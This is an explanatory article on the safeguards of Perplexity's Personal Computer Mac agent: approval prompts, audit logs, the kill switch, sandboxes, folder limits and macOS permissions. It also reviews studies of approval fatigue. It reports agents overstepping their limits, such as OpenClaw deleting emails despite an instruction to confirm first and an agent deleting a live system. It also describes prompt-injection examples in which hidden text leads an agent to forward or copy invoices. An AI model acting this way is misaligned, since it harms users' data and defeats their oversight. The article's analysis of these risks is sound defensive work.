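# Safeguards and User Control in Perplexity's Personal Computer

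## What is Personal Computer, and what safeguards did Perplexity announce?

Personal Computer is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent for Apple's Mac computers. Its maker, Perplexity, is known for a search engine that looks up web pages and writes an answer from them. An agent is an AI system that can use software tools to take actions as well as answer questions. For example, if a user asks it to tidy a folder, it moves and renames the files. Perplexity announced Personal Computer on 11 March 2026 as software that runs around the clock on a Mac mini, Apple's smallest desktop computer, and works with the owner's files, apps and online accounts. The company said that users would keep control, with an agent that asks for approval before sensitive actions, keeps a record of every session, and has a kill switch that lets them step in immediately.

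### One request, from goal to finished work

AppleInsider, a news site about Apple products, explained in March how the system handles a request. In its example, a user wants to show photographs from a desktop folder on a website and states only that goal. The request goes to Perplexity Computer, the cloud service underneath Personal Computer. There, one AI model splits the goal into subtasks, assigns each to a sub-agent (another AI with a narrower job) and combines the results. One sub-agent may gather data while another writes documents, and the coordinating model can also order new software if the job needs it. The Mac app gives the agents access to the folder, so they can rename the pictures or resize them for the web without the user asking for either change.

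Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that a traditional operating system takes instructions, while "an AI operating system takes objectives" (The Next Web, *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent*, 2026). A user who states only an objective leaves the agent to choose the steps, and the safeguards are meant to give the user back some of that choice.

In the product's first months, most of the computing took place on Perplexity's servers. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* (2026) described a hybrid in which reasoning happens in the cloud while files remain accessible on the Mac. Perplexity's text from May, which appears in MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026), also assigned planning and heavier work to the cloud. The Mac mini has to stay switched on and give the agent access to its owner's files and apps, but it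 does not have to be powerful.

Personal Computer has wide access to a user's files, apps and online services. In its April launch text, reprinted in Hall's *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers* (2026), Perplexity wrote that the agent could search, read and write files in any folder and work across iMessage, Apple Mail and Calendar. heise online's *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini* reports that a March demonstration video also showed it controlling Finder, Slack and Notes. The agent can operate Comet, Perplexity's browser, and use connectors, which are authorised links to online services such as Gmail, GitHub, Notion and Salesforce. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* notes that Comet lets it work on websites that have no connector. Completing every item on a to-do list, one of the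 uses Perplexity suggests, could involve all of these in a single session.

Personal Computer can work while the user is away from the desk. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager* described an agent that watches connected services for triggers and acts when one occurs. A user can also start a task from an iPhone and come back to find it done. HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* reported that the agent works in the background until it needs the user to approve or decide something.

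### From the cloud to the Mac

Perplexity Computer came first, in late February 2026, and Perplexity argued at the time that it was safe because it did not run on the user's machine. As Goldman reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (2026), Srinivas compared agents that run locally, with broad access to files, passwords and settings, to malware because they can easily damage or expose data. Perplexity's service ran in a locked-down cloud environment, used 19 AI models and was open only to subscribers of Max, the company's most expensive plan.

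About two weeks later, Perplexity announced a version that can access the owner's machine. The February argument does not cover this version, because an app on a person's Mac can delete files that a remote computer without them could not. Perplexity now had to rely on specific controls instead of running the software on a separate computer.

Perplexity announced Personal Computer at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. Customers would supply their own Mac mini, join a waitlist and pay for Max, which cost $200 a month and included 10,000 computing credits. On 16 April Perplexity released the product to Max subscribers and people on the waitlist. By then it ran on any Mac with macOS 14 or later, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac*, though Perplexity still recommended a Mac mini for continuous work. On 7 May Perplexity released a new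 Mac app and opened Personal Computer to Enterprise customers and subscribers to the $20-a-month Pro plan. Pro cost $17 a month for people who paid by the year, according to heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*.

Perplexity's name for the product has since shifted. In September the company introduced Hybrid Compute, which divides work between models on the Mac and in the cloud. Voorhees still used the name "Personal Computer" in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (2026). On 20 October Perplexity introduced a local mode that runs both the model and the agent on the Mac. Its post about that mode, which Hall quoted in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (2026), used the name "Perplexity Computer". Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, likewise lists Search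 and Computer as Perplexity's two main options. Since the newer name also covers the cloud service, "Personal Computer" is still the clearer name for the agent on the Mac.

### OpenClaw

Srinivas's remark about malware was aimed at OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 and that was known for a time as Clawdbot and then Moltbot. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, uses large language models from other companies and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Enthusiasts bought Mac minis to run it. Steinberger later joined OpenAI, and a foundation took over the software. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) described OpenClaw as having minimal guardrails, and reported that Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity were rushing to release agents or add-ons that businesses would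 find easier to accept. Nvidia built services around OpenClaw to make it more secure, while Perplexity offered a replacement and presented its approval rule, logs and kill switch as the reasons to prefer it.

### The promises and their dates

Perplexity's March wording on safeguards appears in Macworld's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a Mac mini running an AI OS* (2026). Perplexity made further promises with its April and May releases. The earliest press reports of each follow.

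| Safeguard | Date | Wording or substance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 11 March 2026 | "Sensitive actions require approval" | Macworld |
| Audit trail | 11 March 2026 | A "full audit trail" for every session | Macworld |
| Kill switch | 11 March 2026 | "gives users immediate control" | Macworld |
| Sandbox for queries | 11 March 2026 | Each query runs in its own "secure sandbox" | Macworld |
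| Two-factor authentication | 16 April 2026 | Applies to tasks that the user starts from an iPhone | Hall |
| Sandbox for new files | 16 April 2026 | The agent creates files in a secure sandbox | MacRumors |
| Reversible actions | 16 April 2026 | Actions are "auditable and reversible" | MacRumors |
| Folder selection | May 2026 | The user chooses which folders the agent may work with | heise online |
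| Approval for entering data on websites | None in the launch coverage | None | None |

Some reports described the approval rule as stricter than Perplexity did. OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, a brief on a longer news story about the March conference, described the product as "requiring all actions to be confirmed by the user". Çelebi (2026), in *Perplexity rolls out Personal Computer AI for Mac users*, wrote of "mandatory user confirmation for actions". Perplexity's own phrase was "sensitive actions", and Neowin and The Next Web both kept the word "sensitive". The narrower version is more credible because it comes from the company and fits the product. An agent that asked before every rename would stall while sorting a messy downloads folder, and it could do nothing overnight. By April, AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on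 AI operator* (2026) was looser still, saying that actions "can require approval". The strength of the safeguard therefore depends heavily on what counts as sensitive, which the March wording does not define.

News outlets described the other two March promises slightly differently from Perplexity. Perplexity promised an audit trail for every session, while heise online reported one for every action, which would be a much more detailed record. TechRadar's *AI is the Computer* described the kill switch as an immediate shutdown if the agent goes rogue, and Neowin called it a remote switch. Perplexity's own phrase, "immediate control", could mean either of those or just a pause button.

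A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach, so that faulty or hostile code can damage only what the sandbox contains. Perplexity has used the word for different things. In March it described how Perplexity runs each query, in April the place where the agent creates files, and in May a "secure cloud sandbox" for heavier tasks. None of these sandboxes, as described, puts the user's existing documents out of the agent's reach. The April launch text offered reading and writing in any folder, and a sandbox in a data centre cannot contain a bad edit to a spreadsheet on the Mac. October's local mode added a sandbox for code and tools on the Mac itself, according to Voorhees (2026) in *Perplexity Computer’s Local-First Approach to Agents*.

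Folder selection comes closer to limiting what the agent can touch. It follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. An agent that sorts receipts, for example, should see the receipts folder but not the medical records beside it. When Perplexity said "any folder" in April, it may have meant any folder the user picks, in which case nothing changed in May. But the phrase emphasized how much the agent could access, and the first clear report of a limit came only after the release to Pro users. heise online mentioned choosing folders as one setup step, alongside granting the macOS accessibility permission that lets the agent control the Mac.

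There is less public information about safeguards for websites. In November 2025, before Personal Computer existed, Perplexity described confirmation prompts for the AI assistant in Comet. The assistant pauses to ask permission before it logs in to a site, opens a personal account or completes a purchase, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. Personal Computer can operate Comet, so it may inherit these prompts, but press coverage of the March, April and May launches does not confirm this. The coverage also includes no rule about typing a user's data into a web form.

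Reports disagree on two-factor authentication, a second check by code or device. In its April text, Perplexity tied it to tasks that begin on an iPhone. AppleInsider reported that sensitive actions in such tasks require it. By contrast, heise online reported that Perplexity requests access to the user's phone to confirm two-factor queries, and called this probably the most dangerous step of the setup. If the agent can answer the second check itself, the check no longer proves that a person is present.

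Reporters could do little to test these safeguards at launch. heise online wrote that it was not yet clear how undoing the agent's actions would work in practice. Cult of Mac found the kill switch and audit trail reassuring in principle but objected that they leave the user to monitor the agent. It advised cautious readers to wait for independent security audits.

### Four ways the agent can do harm

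Whether these controls are enough depends on what can go wrong, and with an agent of this reach there are four main possibilities.

The agent can misunderstand its user. Someone who asks it to tidy a downloads folder may want the files sorted, but the agent may delete old ones. This can happen without an attack, and the agent may still report success. The damage depends on what the agent can access. Axios reported that a person at Amazon Web Services set an agent's permissions incorrectly, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. James Everingham, whose company Guild.ai helps businesses manage agents, told Axios that agents will use all the access they have to reach a goal.

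Other people can misdirect Personal Computer, usually through prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction. A stranger might send an email containing an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to a certain address, perhaps in white letters on a white background. A human reader would ignore the instruction or never see it, but a language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text and can confuse the two. Personal Computer routinely reads mail, messages and web pages, so an attacker can send it instructions without breaking into the Mac.

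The agent can disclose data through an attack, through a mistake such as sending an attachment to the wrong colleague, or in normal operation, since it was built to do most of its reasoning on Perplexity's servers. Disclosure can also be indirect. Meta confirmed to Axios that one of its in-house agents had posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information, according to earlier reporting that Axios cited. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone looked at the information.

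Finally, the agent can act faster than its user can respond. Software can work through an inbox before a person notices a problem and finds the right button. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, learned this when OpenClaw began mass-deleting her emails, as Palazzolo recounts in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*. Perplexity sells Personal Computer for work that continues while its owner is away, so hours may pass before anyone sees the first wrong action.

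## What does limiting the agent to chosen folders protect?

Folder selection is the only control Perplexity gives the user that can work while nobody is watching, because someone has to answer an approval prompt or press the kill switch. If the user has shared only a receipts folder, and the limit holds, the agent cannot delete photographs in another folder, even when the user is asleep.

The user chooses the folders during setup. The agent can search, read and write files in them, and AppleInsider reports that it can also rename and modify those files. Press coverage mentions no read-only option, so a user who asks the agent to total a year of receipts apparently also lets it change them, subject to any approval rule that applies.

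macOS can partly make up for this. Finder's Get Info window lets an owner mark a folder and its contents as read-only. Such file permissions apply to every app, and no privacy setting overrides them, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), an explainer from a site about Macs. They also stop the owner's own apps from saving changes, however, and software that runs under the owner's account can usually switch them back.

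### Who enforces the limit

macOS has its own system for guarding private files, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). An app needs the user's consent before it can open certain locations. The Eclectic Light Company lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive, other cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. The user can later turn each app's access to a location on or off in System Settings, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains.

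These switches are coarser than the choice Perplexity offers. If a user selects a folder called Taxes inside Documents, macOS may give the Perplexity app access to all of Documents, and Perplexity's own software would have to keep the agent inside Taxes. The switches also may not show all of an app's access, because choosing something in a standard Open dialog can lift the restriction on a protected folder without changing the setting. A folder that the user created directly in the home folder is not on the list, so an ordinary app can usually read it without a prompt.

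Press reports do not establish whether macOS or Perplexity's software enforces the folder choice. TCC normally applies the main app's permissions to any helper program the app starts, so a limit in macOS would cover the helpers too. A limit in Perplexity's software would cover only the tools that include Perplexity's check. If the agent can also run commands or operate Finder, it may be able to reach files outside Taxes even if its file tool cannot open them.

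A folder grant can cover only a small part of an agent's access to a computer. In the documentation for its Quick desktop app, a similar product, Amazon's cloud division AWS lists folder access as one of several local tools, alongside browser automation and code execution. Each tool runs with the user's operating system permissions.

### What each macOS permission opens

Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* describes the permissions an agent might need. The table compares them with what reporters have found about Personal Computer.

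| Permission | What it opens | Does Personal Computer request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and Folders | Files in particular locations, such as Documents | Probably, since users choose folders, but no report names this permission |
| Full Disk Access | All files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, plus backups and some settings for all users | Only an unofficial guide reports it |
| Accessibility | Control of the Mac through scripts and system commands | Yes, according to heise online |
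| Screen & System Audio Recording | The contents of the screen and the Mac's sound | No reliable report |
| Automation | Access to other apps and control of them | No reliable report |

Accessibility, the only permission that reporters have reliably confirmed, is among the most powerful. Apple provides it for software such as voice-control tools, which have to read windows and press buttons for the user. Apple warns in *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* that an app with this permission also gains access to contacts, calendars and other information, and it advises users to grant it only to apps they know and trust.

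Accessibility could let the agent get around the folder limit. Even if macOS stops the Perplexity app from reading a medical letter, the agent might open the letter in Preview, Apple's document viewer, and read the text from Preview's window. Perplexity's March video showed the agent controlling Finder, the app people use to browse their files. Perplexity may block this workaround, but no published test shows that it does.

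The evidence on Full Disk Access is weaker. An unofficial setup guide from Times of AI (2026) tells users to grant it so that the agent can read, organise and search local files, but does not mention folder selection. heise online, which worked from Perplexity's own setup information, reported folder selection and Accessibility but not Full Disk Access, though it did not present its list as complete. heise online is the better source, but it remains unclear whether users need to grant Full Disk Access.

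Whether the agent has Full Disk Access matters most for Messages and Mail. The permission covers both apps' data, so an agent that has it could search years of conversations directly from the disk. Without it, the agent would probably have to work through the apps, which is slower and easier for a person at the desk to notice. Users can check their own Macs, because the Full Disk Access page in System Settings lists every app that has requested the permission.

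Apple has become more cautious about Full Disk Access as agents have spread. In October, it planned new controls on the permission because autonomous agents put private data at risk, according to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026). AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026) described AI apps that could access far more data than users meant to share. The new approach appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November, although The Eclectic Light Company questioned whether it gave users finer control. By 5 December, Apple was strongly advising against giving agents Full Disk Access at all, according to *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026).

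macOS 27, also known as Golden Gate, had already closed one serious gap. Apple moved the database that holds a user's privacy choices, so that an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer rewrite them, as *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* notes. The same post found new protection for the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps, including the Firefox browser. Personal Computer runs on macOS 14 or later, so some of its users will have neither improvement.

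Screen recording is harder to judge from Perplexity's wording. *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Computer "sees your active app" and offers suitable tools. That could mean that the software detects which app is in front, or that it captures what the window shows. OpenAI's computer-use feature needs both Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions on a Mac, according to the company's documentation. An agent that works in any Mac app may well need the same permissions, and Automation would be a natural way to control Mail or Calendar, but neither is confirmed for Personal Computer.

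### Five routes to the same data

The agent can reach personal data through selected folders, native Mac apps, connectors, signed-in browser sessions and whatever is on the screen. Choosing folders limits only the first of these. If a user leaves out the Documents folder, the agent may still be able to read a payslip saved there, because the same document can also be an attachment in Apple Mail, a message in Gmail, a page on the employer's website or an open window.

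Native apps keep their data outside the folders a user would normally choose. Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac* describes an example from Perplexity in which the agent reads a to-do list in Notes and then completes it using iMessage, email, and other sources. Leaving a folder unselected does not protect the conversations in Messages. To keep those private, a user has to refuse the agent access to the app, and how well that refusal works depends on the macOS permissions already granted.

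Connectors bypass the Mac. HotHardware reported that the app works with over 400 of them, in a secure environment on Perplexity's servers. With a Gmail connector, the agent gets mail from Google, not from the Mac's disk, so no macOS setting can restrict it. The user has to limit or remove the connection in the Perplexity or Google account. If a folder that the user left out also has a copy in Google Drive, a Drive connector may give the agent access to that copy.

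A browser session can give the agent access to a service that the user chose not to connect. When someone signs in to a website, the browser stores a token that keeps them signed in, and an agent operating that browser can act as them. Because Personal Computer can operate Comet, declining the Gmail connector achieves little if the user is signed in to Gmail there. Perplexity presented this reach as a benefit in March, when it promised an agent that works across "files, apps, and sessions", according to 9to5Mac.

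The screen exposes whatever is open, which might include a password manager, a document from an unselected folder or a notification with the first lines of a private message. The exposure depends on what the software captures and when, which Perplexity has described only vaguely in public. Closing private windows before starting a task helps, but a notification can still appear while the task runs overnight.

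### What the sandbox covers

Perplexity's published wording supports narrower claims about the sandbox than some coverage, which gave the impression that it contains all of this. Abdullahi, for example, raised the worry about giving an AI access to iMessages and files, then answered it by reporting that the system runs in a sandbox.

The best-documented sandbox runs in the cloud and handles heavier tasks. In the May text reprinted by MacTech, Perplexity says it uses this sandbox to save computing resources. Faulty code that runs there cannot directly damage the user's disk. But the sandbox does not limit what the agent does on the Mac, and a task can send private files to the cloud.

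Perplexity's claim that the agent creates files in a secure sandbox is less clear. Coverage does not explain whether the sandbox is on the Mac or in the cloud, or how finished files reach the user's folders. The sandbox would protect existing documents if the agent edited copies and replaced the originals only after the user agreed. Perplexity has not promised that, and AppleInsider describes the agent modifying files on the machine.

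A sandbox around the Mac app would be the most relevant to folder selection. macOS offers one that limits which files an app can open, using rules that are fixed in the app's signature and that the user cannot change. It applies only to apps built to use it. Apple requires it for apps in the Mac App Store, but heise online found that the Perplexity app was available only from Perplexity. No report shows that Perplexity adopted Apple's sandbox anyway. A user can check by adding the Sandbox column in Activity Monitor, the Mac's built-in tool for inspecting running programs.

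The first clear claim of a sandbox on the Mac came with October's local mode. Hall reported that the agent can still work with local files, Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers if the user gives permission, so the sandbox must allow some access outside it. The coverage leaves out the important detail of how Perplexity controls that access.

A Tom's Guide reviewer had the same concern about Portable Computer, Perplexity's related product for Linux machines with Nvidia hardware. It can run system commands and keeps code and tools inside a local sandbox. In *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*, the reviewer accepted that the sandbox gives some separation from the rest of the machine, but wanted to know exactly what the agent could access and how the permissions worked.

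### A tax folder, Messages and Gmail

Suppose a user wants help with a tax return. They select only the Taxes folder inside Documents, allow the agent to use Messages because their accountant texts them questions, and add a Gmail connector to find receipts. They grant Accessibility during setup, refuse Full Disk Access, and have not signed in to any website in Comet. The table shows what the agent could read, assuming the connector covers the whole mailbox, as mail connectors normally do.

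| Data | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|
| Returns and receipts in the Taxes folder | Yes, and it can change them |
| A medical letter elsewhere in Documents | Not if the folder limit holds, though it might open the letter in another app |
| The same letter as a Gmail attachment | Yes, through the connector |
| Texts from the accountant | Yes, through Messages |
| Texts from family, friends or a doctor | Probably, since no report describes a limit by conversation |
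| Login codes that arrive by text | Yes, if the Mac receives the user's texts |
| A work account in Apple Mail | The user has not allowed it, but an agent that can control the Mac might open Mail |
| A bank account on the web | No, unless the agent or the user signs in |

If the agent misunderstands a request to remove duplicates, the folder limit should still keep its file tool from deleting anything outside Taxes. The limit does much less for privacy, because Gmail and Messages probably contain more about the user's life than the tax folder does.

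Access to Gmail and Messages is also riskier together than separately. Many websites send password-reset links by email and login codes by text. An agent that can read both could in principle get into accounts that the user never shared with it, including the bank in the last row. That would take a serious error or a successful attack, but a user who granted both permissions to find tax receipts may not realise that they make it possible.

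The user could do without the Gmail connector and the Messages permission by saving the relevant attachments into the Taxes folder and pasting in the accountant's questions, but that means doing by hand some of the work the agent was supposed to take over. Nothing in the coverage suggests that access to Gmail or Messages ends automatically once the return is finished.

### A separate Mac

A dedicated computer protects files better than a folder setting, because an agent cannot open or delete files that are not on the machine or in any account it can reach. OpenClaw users often use a dedicated computer already (Fortune, 2026). For Personal Computer, a careful setup is a Mac mini with its own Apple Account, its own Google account and copies of only the files that a job needs.

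On such a machine, the agent can reach very little through any of the five routes. Messages has no personal conversations, Comet isn't signed in to a bank, and the screen shows only the agent's work. Even Full Disk Access would expose mainly copies of files. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the original is still on the owner's main computer. This protection also holds even if Perplexity's software fails to enforce a folder limit correctly.

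Perplexity recommends a Mac mini for continuous work, but the setup it advertised in March did little to isolate the agent. According to The Next Web, the software had constant access to everything on the machine and to accounts such as Gmail and Slack. A buyer who follows that model has the same personal data on a second computer.

Signing in to a personal Apple Account on the Mac mini removes much of the separation. Depending on which iCloud services the user turns on, the Mac mini may receive their iCloud files, messages, photos, contacts and saved passwords. If they keep their Desktop and Documents folders in iCloud, both will appear on the Mac mini. Changes sync in both directions, so if the agent deletes a file from iCloud Drive on the Mac mini, the file also disappears from the user's other devices. Apple's *Mac User Guide* explains that a person can also use an Apple Account to log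 in to another Mac's shared files if both Macs have that account set up.

Signing in to a personal Google account in the Comet browser has a similar effect. It gives the agent access to the owner's Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and possibly to other websites where they log in with Google. The separate machine would then protect only the files stored solely on the main Mac and whatever is on that Mac's screen.

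Sharing individual items with the agent's own accounts preserves more of the benefit. For example, the owner could give the agent's account view-only access to the tax folder in Google Drive. Google would then enforce the limit on its servers, whatever permissions the Perplexity app had on the Mac mini. This works well for a defined job such as a tax return, but not for some uses that Perplexity promotes, such as replying to incoming messages and email, because those require access to the owner's accounts.

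## Which actions need approval, and how reliable is approval?

Perplexity does not appear to have published a list of the sensitive actions that need approval in Personal Computer. The most specific account, Analytics Insight's *Perplexity ‘Personal Computer’ Goes Live*, reports that users have to approve actions involving sensitive data or external communication. Sending an email clearly qualifies, but deleting a folder of holiday photographs may not, because it involves no external communication and the photographs may not count as sensitive.

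Reviews of the Mac app have not reproduced any of its approval prompts, so it is unclear how much the prompts tell the user. The closest evidence is a test of the cloud agent on a personal blog, mejba.me's *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*. The reviewer complained that the agent never asked a clarifying question and could spend hundreds of credits on the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence. An approval prompt might not catch that kind of error, because a user who sees "Send this report?" may agree without noticing that the report is about the wrong company.

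### The earlier rule in Comet

Perplexity had already set a more specific rule for its browser. In a post on 14 November 2025, reproduced in LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* (2025), Srinivas announced that Comet's assistant would ask permission before taking over a task or making a transaction. According to ICAI, users could browse for themselves, let the assistant browse once, or authorise it to act automatically whenever an opportunity arose. ICAI describes the separate pauses before logins, personal accounts and purchases as mandatory, so they presumably still apply after a user chooses the automatic option.

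Comet also added a panel where users can block tasks on particular websites in advance or turn off the assistant's web actions altogether, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025).

The March promise seems to extend Comet's 2025 rule to the whole computer. That rule covers website actions such as logging in and buying things, but not emptying a folder or sending a text, which an agent on a Mac can also do.

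There is little independent evidence of how often Comet asks for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports in its *Comet* entry that its researchers had not seen a case in which the agent requested approval. This is weak evidence that Comet doesn't ask, because the researchers worked from public information, used demos where they could and ran no experiments. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which Perplexity's browser agent completed a web survey in all ten attempts with a minimal instruction and default settings. However, the test counted completed surveys, so it does not show whether the agent paused to ask for approval along the way.

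### Who decides what is sensitive?

Perplexity's software determines when users must approve an action, but the company has not explained whether it follows a fixed list or relies on an AI model's judgement. A fixed list is predictable but can miss unusual cases, while a model can take context into account but may treat the same action differently on different days.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured that second problem. A language model used the descriptions of software tools to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a complete ban on each type of action, 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered were not blocked because of how the model had labeled them. When the model reclassified ten deliberately difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels. Yan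 concluded that the method was not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

Perplexity's newer features suggest that users may have to specify some of the actions that need approval. In October 2026 the company introduced Automations, which run on a schedule or in response to events and can pause for review before "consequential actions", according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of its changelog. The November notes introduced "teammates", agents with ongoing jobs, and included a sample instruction to answer customer emails and "Check with me before any refund." Refunds are an obvious candidate for requiring approval by default, yet in this example the user has to ask for it. Such an instruction may also fail. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails even though she had told it to confirm first, and Yan cites this case to argue that a written instruction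 is not necessarily an enforced limit.

It is also unclear whether a Personal Computer user can grant permanent permission. Comet's automatic option is a precedent, and many agents have an "always allow" button. The button saves time, but it applies the user's decision about one action to later actions they have not seen. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may be tired of answering.

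### Comparison with Claude in Chrome

Perplexity does not publish a list of actions that need approval, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, does. Its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has three modes: the user approves actions, an automated check reviews them, or Claude skips approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode and others that Claude may not take at all. The table compares these rules with what is known about Perplexity's products.

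| Action | Personal Computer | Comet's assistant, November 2025 | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data on a website | No published rule | No specific rule reported | Asks if the data may be sensitive |
| Sending a message | Asks, according to Analytics Insight | No specific rule reported | No separate rule, but manual mode covers it |
| Deleting files or emails | No published rule | No specific rule reported | Prohibited if permanent |
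| Making a purchase | May inherit Comet's rule | Asks | Prohibited |
| Logging in | May inherit Comet's rule | Asks | No separate rule |
| Reading private information | No published rule | Asks before opening a personal account | Manual mode asks for access to each site |

A Claude user can grant permanent permission for a website, but Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation there. Users can review and revoke these permissions in the settings.

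Anthropic's list also has gaps. Sending messages appears under neither heading, although a message can do serious damage, and the guide only advises users to supervise Claude closely when it sends messages in their name. The prohibitions also make the extension less useful, since Claude users have to complete purchases themselves, while Comet can finish a grocery order after one approval. Even so, users can read Anthropic's list and decide whether it suits them before they install the extension, whereas Personal Computer users have to run the agent to discover its rules.

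### Approval from an iPhone

Perplexity's post on X largely settles the disagreement between AppleInsider and heise online over two-factor authentication. Abdullahi quotes the company as saying that when a user starts a task from an iPhone, Personal Computer can "operate on your desktop and local files using 2FA". The check therefore seems to protect the link between the phone and the Mac by confirming that the owner sent the task.

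The post does not support AppleInsider's claim that sensitive actions trigger the check. heise online also links access to the phone with starting tasks remotely, which fits the post if the owner confirms their identity on the phone. Nothing in the post suggests the more alarming reading, that the agent collects login codes for the owner's bank or email.

Two-factor authentication does not replace approval. It can stop someone with a stolen password from giving the Mac instructions, but it does not help when the agent misunderstands instructions from the Mac's owner.

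Perplexity also advertises remote approval but gives little detail. Another of its posts, copied on the aggregator traeai, invites users to "Manage agentic actions wherever you are". This implies that users can answer approval prompts from their phones, but the post doesn't describe what appears on the screen. Answering by phone keeps a task from stalling while the user is out, but the user may not have a convenient way to open the files involved. If the agent needs permission overnight, it presumably has to wait, and several requests may have accumulated by morning.

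### Reading without a prompt

Approval rules usually cover actions that change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, lets file reads run without review because they cannot modify anything, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is less sensible for an agent that can search someone's messages than for one working in a folder of code.

An approval rule that covers only actions such as sending or deleting may not prompt the user when the agent reads private data. Suppose a user asks Personal Computer to find their accountant's latest question, and the agent searches Messages and also reads a friend's text about a medical diagnosis. Analytics Insight's phrase "sensitive data" could cover reading that text, but Perplexity has not confirmed this. If the agent later emails the accountant, the user may be asked to approve the email, but only after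 the agent has read the friend's text.

People do object to an assistant reading their private information when asked. Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Among the 34 participants who had to approve every action, only 12 allowed the assistant to read private messages, and 12 allowed it to read recent bank transactions. Another group of 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "never" 16 times, and ten of those choices concerned private information.

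An approval prompt may not show what the agent read earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless they know where the file's contents came from.

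### How people respond to repeated prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on approval, all from Claude Code. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had a whole proposal to consider.

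Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary approval prompt. The command would not have run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results may exaggerate the problem for Personal Computer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, while a Mac owner is protecting their own files. The prompts programmers see also contain technical commands that are harder to judge than "Send this email to Anna". Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that it wanted customers to use instead of manual approval. The decline over a session is still hard to dismiss, because the same tester pool did worse as the prompts accumulated.

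Yan's participants did much better. Those asked to review every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They still missed about 40% of the overreaching actions, even though the prompts used plain language and the study took about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for fatigue.

Letting people write their own rules did not help. Yan's rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was working. When prompted, participants in this group approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. This was a higher rate than in the group that had to approve everything, although the comparison is imperfect because only some participants saw each prompt. The rule-setting group reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

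The content of an approval prompt also matters. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
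| The above, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
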